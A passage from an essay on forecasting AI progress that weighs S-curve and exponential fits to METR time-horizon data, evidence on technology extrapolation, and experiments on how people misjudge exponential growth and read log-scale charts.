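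The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. A two-part model with exponentials can reproduce METR's curve exactly if its second part shrinks to zero, so it should never do worse on the same data. It did eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

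The logistic curve also fits the older models badly. A logistic curve's doubling time lengthens from the start and is twice as long by the inflection point, whereas METR's doubling times had become shorter. A logistic curve with this inflection point that fits the newest model would give GPT-4 a time horizon of around four seconds, which is wrong by a factor of about 90 but adds only 29 squared minutes to GPT-4's error.

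I think minutes are a legitimate unit for someone who cares mainly about the newest systems. But whether the curve appears to bend depends largely on the choice between minutes and logarithms, and we can't use the measurements to make that choice.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their curve, but a logistic curve's ceiling is always twice its value at the inflection point, here 6 June 2025. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the models on either side of that date are o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of roughly 206 minutes, or three and a half hours.

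Before the paper appeared, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the same set of tasks at 289 minutes, which is above this ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 isn't among the paper's 15 models. On its own, the estimate was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

METR measured later models on new tasks, which raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the simple logistic curve's ceiling by 55% gives 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same week as the paper, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, although the low end of its interval was 5. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more, and GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The change in tasks can't plausibly explain all of the gap between these results and the ceiling, so the curve was wrong about where progress would level off.

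The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had effectively debunked the paper on the day it came out. That criticism is fair for the simple curve but too strong for the whole paper. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. However, *Position*, a later conference version, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". One wrong estimate of the ceiling also doesn't show that there is no ceiling, and a logistic curve refitted to the newer data will have a higher one.

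### Several S-curves in a row

The paper's more interesting proposal is that AI progress consists of successive technologies, each with its own S-curve. In the two-part model, a system's time horizon is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the added ability from training it to reason step by step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. Ge and colleagues estimated that b passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that r would reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were already improving more slowly when reasoning training was introduced, and the gains from that training kept total ability growing.

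This version's forecast was similar to METR's old trend until about July 2026, so results on that trend before then could not have refuted it. The first models of 2026 rose well above the trend. If the time horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached only about six hours by June 2026, half of what Opus 4.6 had achieved in February.

The model also limits later growth. By June 2026, b is past half its ceiling and r is at half of its own, so each can at most double and the total can at most quadruple, to less than about 23 hours. GPT-6 Astra's working week is longer than that, so the fitted two-part model has probably failed as well, though differences in the tasks could explain some of the gap.

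The general idea can survive this, because someone could add a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues support it with a theorem about a simplified product of k S-curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) is the standard logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between inflection points. Each factor grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time until its inflection point, then flattens. With three factors, the product at first grows about 20-fold per unit of time. The rate falls to about 7-fold after the first factor flattens and 2.7-fold after the second, and growth stops after the third. Over any short stretch, the product looks exponential.

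The theorem implies that growth slows at every inflection point, which is the opposite of what METR measured. In the two-part model, the "1 +" in the formula avoids this problem by keeping reasoning from having much effect until r is large enough, so growth can speed up when a new technology arrives. But the theorem leaves that term out, so it applies to a different model from the one fitted to the data.

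The disagreement is then about whether new technologies will keep arriving in time. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's extrapolation as implicitly assuming that they will, and say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning. I agree that a curve fitted to past models can't settle it.

### Whether progress has sped up

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested how well different curves would have predicted the performance of later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon itself grows exponentially.

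The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, used it to predict later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. This is a much better test than checking how well a curve fits the data used to produce it, because adding constants to a curve doesn't automatically improve its predictions.

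On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held under different ways of preparing the data, such as including only major releases or filling in values between releases.

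The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it offers little evidence about whether progress will level off. None of the eight curves was an S-curve. The researchers restricted several to either staying straight or accelerating, and only the two made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The best predictor also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have fitted a separate line to reasoning models that didn't yet exist.

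Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues therefore describe past progress similarly, with reasoning starting a second wave. They differ over whether to fit a straight line or an S-curve to that wave.

The essay *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates each model's ability from METR's individual task results, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It then assumes that ability rises over time in one of four ways: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well. The straight line predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time by September 2028, and the quadratic predicts the same by November 2027. With the curve that levels off, they almost never reach that level.

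A commenter on the essay pointed out that METR has data back to GPT-2 and suggested that including the older models would make a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve fit better. The essay's author refitted the curves to all the models, but the curves remained hard to tell apart. Older data can show that growth sped up in 2024, but not what will happen to the faster growth.

Growth could also slow sharply without reaching a plateau, continuing exponentially at a lower rate. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have grown tenfold a year recently, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers can increase compute for reinforcement learning unusually fast only while it is a small part of their total spending. METR's November 2026 update still implied growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared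 by then.

### Two arguments about S-curves

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, for drawing exponential curves through scores on four tests, even though none of the scores can exceed 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on work tasks, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and reached 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% by about 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the latest eight models all scored below the curve. The essay concludes that an S-curve suits these tests better and that the scores are evidence of slowing improvement.

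The criticism of the curves is correct, but the conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because scores level off near 100% even if the system keeps improving at the same rate, as in the imaginary test earlier. The scores are evidence against exponential growth in scores, but little evidence against exponential growth in the system's abilities.

METR's time horizon has no such limit, so the essay offers a different argument, that developers may simply be running AI systems for longer. In that case, the growth comes from using more of a resource, not from using it better. The best reply is that the time horizon measures how much human work a system can complete, so an increase still benefits the user. But the objection matters for forecasting, because growth that depends on ever longer runs could stop when they become too expensive.

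In the Astral Codex Ten essay discussed earlier, Scott Alexander argues the opposite, that people tend to predict the bend far too early. United Nations forecasters, for example, kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. He ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first among such mistakes. He thinks anyone who expects AI to stop short of a particular level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

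Alexander's examples are a good warning against the habits that Sandberg and colleagues describe, but he chose them because the forecasters were wrong, and a list of failures on one side can't show how often each kind of forecast fails. He himself mentions airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, so someone who had extended that trend would have been badly wrong.

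A forecast from Lindy's law also depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Alexander counts from 2019, but he also describes the rule as measuring the time since a trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found that this trend changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and counting from then gives it less than two more years instead of seven. The rule therefore can't replace knowledge of what is driving the growth. It also doesn't predict a plateau, since the next change could be another acceleration.

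Anyone who predicts whether AI will reach a certain level by 2030 also needs to explain why growth will continue until then or why it will stop sooner. Estimates of the future supply of chips, power, money and training text can help with either explanation.

### Extrapolation in other technologies

A fairer test of extrapolation would count errors in both directions across many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran such a test in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using historical costs for transistors, solar modules, chemicals, household appliances and other products. For each technology, they started from a past date, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies and compared them with the actual costs.

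They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. The mean squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past changes, should then grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the underlying rate of progress and is the larger of the two in long forecasts. With m = 5, the typical error ten years ahead is about five times the error one year ahead. For a technology whose costs vary as much as those of solar modules, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about three. The real errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because one year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

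Trends sometimes changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make extrapolation useless. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this.

These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. But experts don't necessarily do better than extrapolation. For several decades, their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

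Solar power is the best-known case of experts being too pessimistic about a technology. Alexander reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra showing that successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* predicted yearly solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. Farmer and Lafond's data show a similarly persistent trend in the price of solar modules, which fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. They extended that trend and estimated only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

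Among the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger random variations, so their forecasts had wider errors. METR's time horizon for AI has grown faster than any of those technologies improved, even at its slower rate since 2019. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, so their formula may not apply to the length of tasks, but their results give no reason to expect rapid progress to be unusually predictable.

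Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved with more years of past data, up to at least 16 years. Applied to AI, this would favour METR's doubling time since 2019 over its much shorter doubling time since 2024. Epoch AI's results favour the recent trend instead, because the faster trend of reasoning models predicted new models better than one line through the whole record. A forecaster who used the longer record would have underestimated AI progress in 2026, but could still be more accurate over ten years than one who used the recent trend, if the recent speedup is temporary.

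*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which forecasts from total production. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too. We would expect this if production mostly grew at a steady rate, because the two methods then give nearly the same forecast. Likewise, while compute grows at a steady rate, forecasting AI progress from compute gives nearly the same result as forecasting it from time.

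## Psychological experiments on judging exponential growth

Most people who hear that training compute grows fivefold a year have to judge in their heads what that means. Psychologists and economists have studied such judgments for fifty years. They usually find *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to linear than it is. Someone with the full bias, who treats the growth as linear, would add four times the starting amount each year and expect 21 times as much compute after five years, when the correct figure is 3,125 times.

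### The early experiments

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They showed people a series of pollution index values and asked them to extend it. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. With series like this, Wagenaar and Sagaria often found that two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value.

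People did seem to notice that the numbers were multiplying, but they used far too small a multiplier. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the pattern with a formula. If the true growth factor per step is eᵇ, people continue the series with a factor of

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.7, and would predict about 400 instead of 22,000. As the paper's title says, seeing more of the series didn't help.

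Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when they extended the falling inverse of a growing series, such as land per person instead of people per square kilometre. This held for both numbers and graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers did as well as the statistical norm.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a researcher re-examined one of the field's seminal early studies and judged it seriously flawed, although other researchers were increasingly citing it. The evidence for the bias doesn't depend on any single early study, because later researchers have found the bias in different groups of people, with different tasks, and when participants earned money for accurate answers.

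### Compounding only part of the growth

Economists became interested in the bias because savings and debts grow by compound interest. Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, model a saver who imagines that only part of the interest will itself earn interest. If the saver deposits an amount P at an interest rate i for T years, the value the saver expects is

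P × [(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α) × i × T]

Here α measures the saver's accuracy and differs from the α in Wagenaar's formula. When α is 1, the second term disappears and the saver judges the growth correctly. When α is 0, the saver expects simple interest, so the savings seem to grow in a straight line.

The table shows what three savers would expect from $1,000 at 9% a year. The middle saver has an α of 0.53, the median in Levy and Tasoff's survey of a representative sample of Americans.

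| Years | Correct value (α = 1) | Median saver (α = 0.53) | Fully biased saver (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,090 | $1,090 | $1,090 |
| 10 | $2,367 | $2,017 | $1,900 |
| 20 | $5,604 | $3,385 | $2,800 |
| 40 | $31,409 | $8,141 | $4,600 |

No one makes a mistake in the first year, because there is no interest on interest yet. After ten years the median saver's estimate is 15% too low, and after forty it is 74% too low. A person's intuitions could therefore be quite good for the next year but terrible for the next few decades.

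In the survey, 96% of people had an α below 1, and about a third were fully biased. Levy and Tasoff paid people for accuracy and let them use any tools they liked, including financial calculators and help from friends, so laziness or a lack of calculators can't easily explain the result. Full accuracy was associated with 62% more life savings than full bias, after adjusting for income, education, age and other factors. This is a correlation, and people who save more may learn more about interest as a result.

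To study household finance, Stango and Zinman used a version of Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula in which people expect P to grow to P × (1 + i)^(βT). Levy and Tasoff object that this formula predicts mistakes even before interest compounds. With a β of 0.8, a saver earning 9% a year would expect only 7.1% after the first year. The formula also can't describe people who expect simple interest, and it mispredicts how people judge shrinking quantities. If an asset loses 10% of its value each year, 59% is left after five years, but someone who ignores compounding would expect 50%. Levy and Tasoff found that people do expect too little to be left, whereas the formula predicts that they expect too much.

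Researchers have long disagreed about the form of the bias. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, re-examined another psychologist's results and argued that a polynomial, such as a curve based on the square of time, fitted people's expectations better than a slower exponential. The distinction matters for long forecasts because a person who imagines a slower exponential expects the same percentage growth every year, while one who imagines a polynomial expects the percentage to shrink, and so falls further and further behind.

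### Growth rates, doubling times and time gained

How a question describes growth can greatly change the size of people's errors. In March 2020, during Switzerland's COVID-19 lockdown, Schonger and Sele gave 459 Swiss university students a problem about an epidemic (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). None of the students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In the problem, a country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would cut the daily growth rate to 9%.

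Schonger and Sele randomly divided the students into four groups. Two groups read about daily growth rates, and the other two about the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Within each pair, one group estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days and how many the measures would prevent. The other estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain. The researchers asked everyone not to use a calculator.

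The table gives the median answers, with the share of students whose answers were biased in brackets. A biased answer underestimates the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | With growth rates | With doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
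| Cases avoided in 30 days | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

When growth was fast, the median estimate was too low by a factor of 67 among students who read about growth rates, and by a factor of four among those who read about doubling times. Doubling times make the arithmetic easier. Cases that double every three days double ten times in 30 days, which multiplies them by 1,024. Working from the equivalent growth rate of 26% a day means raising 1.26 to the 30th power, which few people can do in their heads.

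The results also suggest that people don't have one fixed level of bias. In Levy and Tasoff's model, the median answers from students who read growth rates fit an α of about 0.5 when growth was slow but only 0.3 when it was fast. For students who read doubling times, α was about 0.8 when growth was fast. An estimate of the bias from savings that grow a few per cent a year is therefore a poor guide to how badly the same people would misjudge something that grows fivefold.

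Students did worst when they had to compare two growth rates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a second analysis of the same experiment, Schonger and Sele (2021) point out that these errors were larger than the answers to the simpler questions would suggest. When growth was expressed as doubling times, the median answers for the two epidemics were 256,000 and 15,000 cases, a difference of 241,000. But when students were asked directly how many cases the measures would avoid, the median answer was 82,000. Many decisions about AI also depend on comparing two growth rates, for example to estimate how much less compute there would be in 2030 if investment slowed.

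Asking about time instead of cases removed most of the error from the median answers, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose someone thinks that cases grow by 20% a day when they actually grow by 26%. This person would estimate about 231,000 cases after 30 days instead of a million, which is 77% too low. They would also estimate that reaching a million cases takes 38 days instead of 30, which is only 27% too long. But they would count as biased on either question, so the arithmetic can't explain why the share of biased students fell from 90% to 42%.

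The right answer, 30 days, may have helped, since people could easily guess "a month" without understanding the growth. A correct median also doesn't mean most students were correct, because errors in both directions can cancel out. The time question also led to some overestimation. The median student who read growth rates thought the measures would gain 60 days, ten more than they would.

The same change of question can make a disagreement about AI look large or small. Suppose one forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold a year and another expects fourfold. After 4.3 years, the first forecast reaches 1,000 times today's compute and the second reaches 384 times, but the second reaches 1,000 times only about eight months later. Both comparisons are accurate, though a person planning for a particular level of AI would probably find the difference in time more useful.

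It is hard to say how well the remedies work in general because the studies differ. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) had found only about a dozen suitable studies of the bias in epidemics when they published their plan for a systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. The studies' methods and measures of success varied too much to combine the results into one estimate. Researchers have also tried changing how graphs show exponential growth, as in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, but Levy and Tasoff found that a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate made no difference to people's answers.

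### Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it

At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele showed the students the question about fast growth again and asked how most other participants had answered. Among students who had estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought that most others had guessed too low. Yet 90% of the first group and 67% of the second had guessed too low themselves. The students clearly knew about this error, which newspapers were discussing at the time, but knowing about it didn't keep most of them from making it.

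A forecaster who warns that other people don't understand exponentials may understand them no better, because the warning is easy to learn and doesn't require calculating anything.

People also overestimate their own accuracy. Levy and Tasoff tested this by asking participants how much they would pay for the correct answers to questions that earned them money. A person who expects to lose $10 through mistakes should be willing to pay up to $10 to avoid them. Participants lost an average of $13.94 through mistakes but would pay only $5.76 for the correct answers. If their offers reflected what they believed, they expected to earn 74% more than they did. In another of Levy and Tasoff's experiments, participants had to spread their spending over an imaginary lifetime. Many spent too much early and went bankrupt, and they didn't improve with practice.

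*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic from conceptual causes of these errors. A calculator helps people who know that interest compounds but can't work out 1.09 to the 40th power. It doesn't help people who would multiply 9% by 40, because they misunderstand how interest grows. Participants greatly overestimated their accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them, so they apparently couldn't tell which kind of problem they had.

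Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between accuracy and either education or age, and Berg and colleagues cite evidence that people with advanced mathematical training also show the bias. In earlier experiments summarized by Schonger and Sele, teaching people about exponential growth sometimes reduced the bias somewhat and sometimes did almost nothing.

### When the growth itself is uncertain

Growth was steady in all of these experiments, but real growth rates vary from year to year. The average outcome can then be very different from the typical one, and people often confuse the two. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) asked people about an asset worth 10,000 that gains 70% or loses 60% in each period, with equal probability. Participants bet on its value after twelve periods and won €20 if a simulated result fell into the range they had chosen.

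The average change is a gain of 5% per period, so the mean value after twelve periods is about 18,000. But one gain and one loss together multiply the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68. With six of each, the asset ends at

10,000 × 0.68⁶ ≈ 989

which is the median. The mean is so much higher because a few very lucky sequences of gains produce enormous values. There is an 80% chance that the asset ends below 6,400, but only 6% of participants bet on that range. The most popular choice, with 43%, was between 12,800 and 19,200. Someone who simply added up twelve average gains of 5% would expect 16,000, exactly in the middle of that range.

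In another experiment, Ensthaler and colleagues asked 127 students in Berlin for the most likely value of assets that started at 100. The students were far too optimistic, though they made the same mistake that leads people to underestimate steady growth. The table compares the correct answers with those of a person who adds percentages instead of multiplying.

| Possible changes in each period | Most likely value after 12 periods | Value from adding percentages |
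|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 10 | 160 |
| +40% or −30% | 89 | 160 |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 |

Adding percentages greatly overestimates the value of the most volatile asset and greatly underestimates the value of the fastest-growing one. The students mostly erred in the same directions. When returns were very volatile, about 90% of participants overestimated the median. They also expected too narrow a range of outcomes.

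This matters for technology forecasts because Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs also multiplies random yearly changes together. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate faces a similar problem. Suppose that compute is equally likely to grow fourfold, fivefold or sixfold every year for five years. It would then grow by a factor of 1,024, 3,125 or 7,776 in total. The mean of these is 3,975, more than a quarter above the median of 3,125, so two people with identical beliefs could publish forecasts that far apart if one reported the mean and the other the median. This gap is much smaller than for Ensthaler's most volatile asset because AI growth rates have so far been positive every year, but it widens as the forecast gets longer.

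### How far the results apply to AI forecasts

Most of these experiments give people the growth rate and a fixed period, so people only have to calculate the answer. Professional forecasters can do that calculation with a spreadsheet. They still have to judge whether growth is exponential at all, which rate is right and how long it will last, and the experiments provide much less evidence about these judgments.

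One study from the pandemic came closer to everyday conditions by asking people about real events. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, the estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and people underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. People misjudged exponential growth even when it was in the news every day. But they were estimating recent figures, so the study doesn't show how well they would have predicted the following month.

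The researchers in these experiments define the exponential answer as correct, but a lower forecast can be sensible in real situations. At 26% a day, the 974 cases in Schonger and Sele's problem would exceed the world's population after about 69 days, so someone forecasting day 70 should not extend the curve. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes have some natural limit. Even Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants might reasonably have doubted that a pollution index would keep multiplying by 2.7, since governments could act before it rose 150-fold.

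An AI forecast that falls below the exponential trend isn't enough to show that the forecaster has exponential growth bias. The forecaster might expect growth to slow because chips, money or text will run short, and could be right. The bias is a better explanation when people accept the growth rate and the period but still give a final number that is far too low. Researchers can test for this by asking for the growth rate, the period and the final number.

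Correcting for the bias can also lead to the opposite mistake if people apply the correction to the wrong quantity. Someone who has learned to distrust linear forecasts might expect every measure of AI to change exponentially, as compute does, and so overestimate how fast loss will fall or test scores will rise.

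## Experiments on reading logarithmic and linear charts

Most people who follow AI encounter exponential growth in charts, often with a log scale. Because a log scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, it should help people who would otherwise underestimate the growth. Researchers have tested this, many with Covid-19 data. Some concluded that log scales help, and others that newspapers should avoid them.

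### Extending a curve

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by guessing a number. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias. They consistently underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy, perhaps because they sometimes mistook the curve for a quadratic one (based on the square of time). They made smaller errors when the chart had a log scale, the curve had no noise, or they knew more mathematics.

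The range of the axis can also matter. In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary outbreaks and asked how many cases there would be on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). Cases grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, and the correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Each volunteer saw every outbreak on four charts, with a linear or log axis that went up to either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The 10,000-case axis imitated a chart that also includes a country with a more advanced outbreak.

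The volunteers generally guessed too low and did worst with the linear axis that went up to 10,000, which squeezes the early growth into the bottom of the chart. With log scales, their estimates were about right for 31% growth and better than with linear scales for 34%. For faster growth, log scales had little advantage over the linear axis that stopped at 1,000, so much of the benefit of log scales came from avoiding a badly chosen linear range. The range didn't affect estimates on log scales.

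A linear chart of AI training compute has the same problem, because its axis has to extend to the largest run. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run from three years ago is plotted at less than 1% of the chart's height.

### Reading amounts from a chart

People are much worse at judging how much something increased when the chart uses a log scale. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of total US Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With a linear scale, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a log scale. On a similar question about an imaginary infection, their regression results imply that 92% answered correctly with the linear scale and 10%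 with the log scale. Since guessing would have given 50%, the log scale must have led many people to the wrong answer.

Suppose total deaths rise from 4,000 to 12,000 in one week and to 24,000 in the next. The later week has more deaths, 12,000 compared with 8,000, so its rise is taller on a linear scale. But the total tripled in the earlier week and doubled in the later one, so the earlier rise is taller on a log scale. Someone who compares heights will correctly pick the week with more deaths only on the linear chart, and the week with faster percentage growth only on the log chart.

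Scientists make similar mistakes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of members of the Ecological Society of America that received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Respondents saw charts with either two linear axes or two log axes. Overall, 93% interpreted the linear charts correctly, compared with 56% for the log charts. On one question, 86% were correct with the linear charts and 9% with the log charts. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites another study in which engineering undergraduates had significant difficulty with log axes.

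In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, a blog post about the survey, Menge writes that neither age nor career stage made a difference, and that respondents' confidence was unrelated to their understanding. An earlier version of the paper was rejected partly because a referee misread an axis running from 1 to 100 metres as running from 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰. The team emailed about 8,000 people, and those who replied may not be typical, but this can't explain the difference in results between the two kinds of chart, because respondents were assigned to them at random.

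Charts of loss against compute usually have two log axes, like the ones in this survey. Suppose the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.05. Increasing compute from 1 unit to 10 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.89, and increasing it from 10 units to 100 lowers it to 0.79. The two steps look identical on the chart, but the second takes 90 extra units of compute instead of 9 and lowers the loss slightly less.

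### Why log scales both help and mislead

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested both kinds of question in one experiment. They analysed answers from 95 Lithuanian students who had seen imaginary daily Covid-19 cases in three countries plotted on either a linear or a log scale. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Question | Linear scale | Log scale |
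|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| When did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students with the log scale could answer the last question by comparing slopes, without reading any numbers. For the question about day 6, they had to read a point halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000. That point is about 316 on a log scale, so the best available answer was 300, but many chose 500.

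When the students predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, they guessed too low with the linear scale and too high with the log scale. The log scale helped them see where the line was going, but they still had trouble converting its height into a number.

This kind of misreading may also explain a result that seems to contradict Hutzler and colleagues. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, an article about their experiment, Romano and colleagues report that people also made worse predictions with the log scale. Deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in a week. On average, people predicted 63,429 with the linear scale and 71,250 with the log scale, so both groups overestimated.

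A commenter on the article pointed out that the log chart had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. The correct answer is 73% of the way up that gap, and someone who assumed the gap was linear would read that height as about 76,000. Romano and colleagues suggest instead that the high number at the top of the axis influenced people's guesses. If either explanation is right, the problem was in reading the axis, not in extending the line.

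This experiment was also an easier test of the linear scale than Hutzler's. Deaths rose by only 39% over the week, and an exponential curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. In Hutzler's experiment, cases rose at least sevenfold over the ten days people had to predict. The commenter thought log scales might work better for a four-week forecast or for judging whether transmission had slowed, and Romano and colleagues agreed they couldn't rule this out.

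Other evidence on short forecasts also favours linear scales. Ryan and Evers (2021) asked people to predict Covid-19 cases in four countries between one and ten days ahead. Their earlier paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that log scales made people's predictions of growth less accurate, and that education reduced this effect without removing it. It also reports that people considered Covid-19 less dangerous when they saw a log scale. Romano and colleagues found a similar effect on worry, but it was clear only after they adjusted for people's other answers. They also cite a Canadian study in which the scale did not affect people's views.

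Forecasters also need to notice when growth is changing. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) asked people to pick the most different-looking plot from sets of 20 small scatterplots. In each test set, one curve bent more or less sharply than the other 19. The linear and logarithmic scales each had a slight advantage for some pairs of curves. But all the data ranged from about 10 to 100, so the results may not apply to AI charts that cover a millionfold increase.

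A short lesson may help people read log charts. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides explaining the chart and then repeated the questions. Before the lesson, 42% of those with the log scale correctly identified when Spain's cases increased more. Afterwards, 73% of language students and 96% of computer science students did. The new charts also had more labels and gridlines, and there was no control group, so the lesson may not account for all of the improvement.

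### Charts that make rising costs look steady

These experiments on growth put the log scale on the vertical axis. A log scale on the horizontal axis can cause the opposite error, because it makes a curve with diminishing returns look straight. Toby Ord, who also argues that scaling laws show poor returns, calls this kind of chart a "log-x chart".

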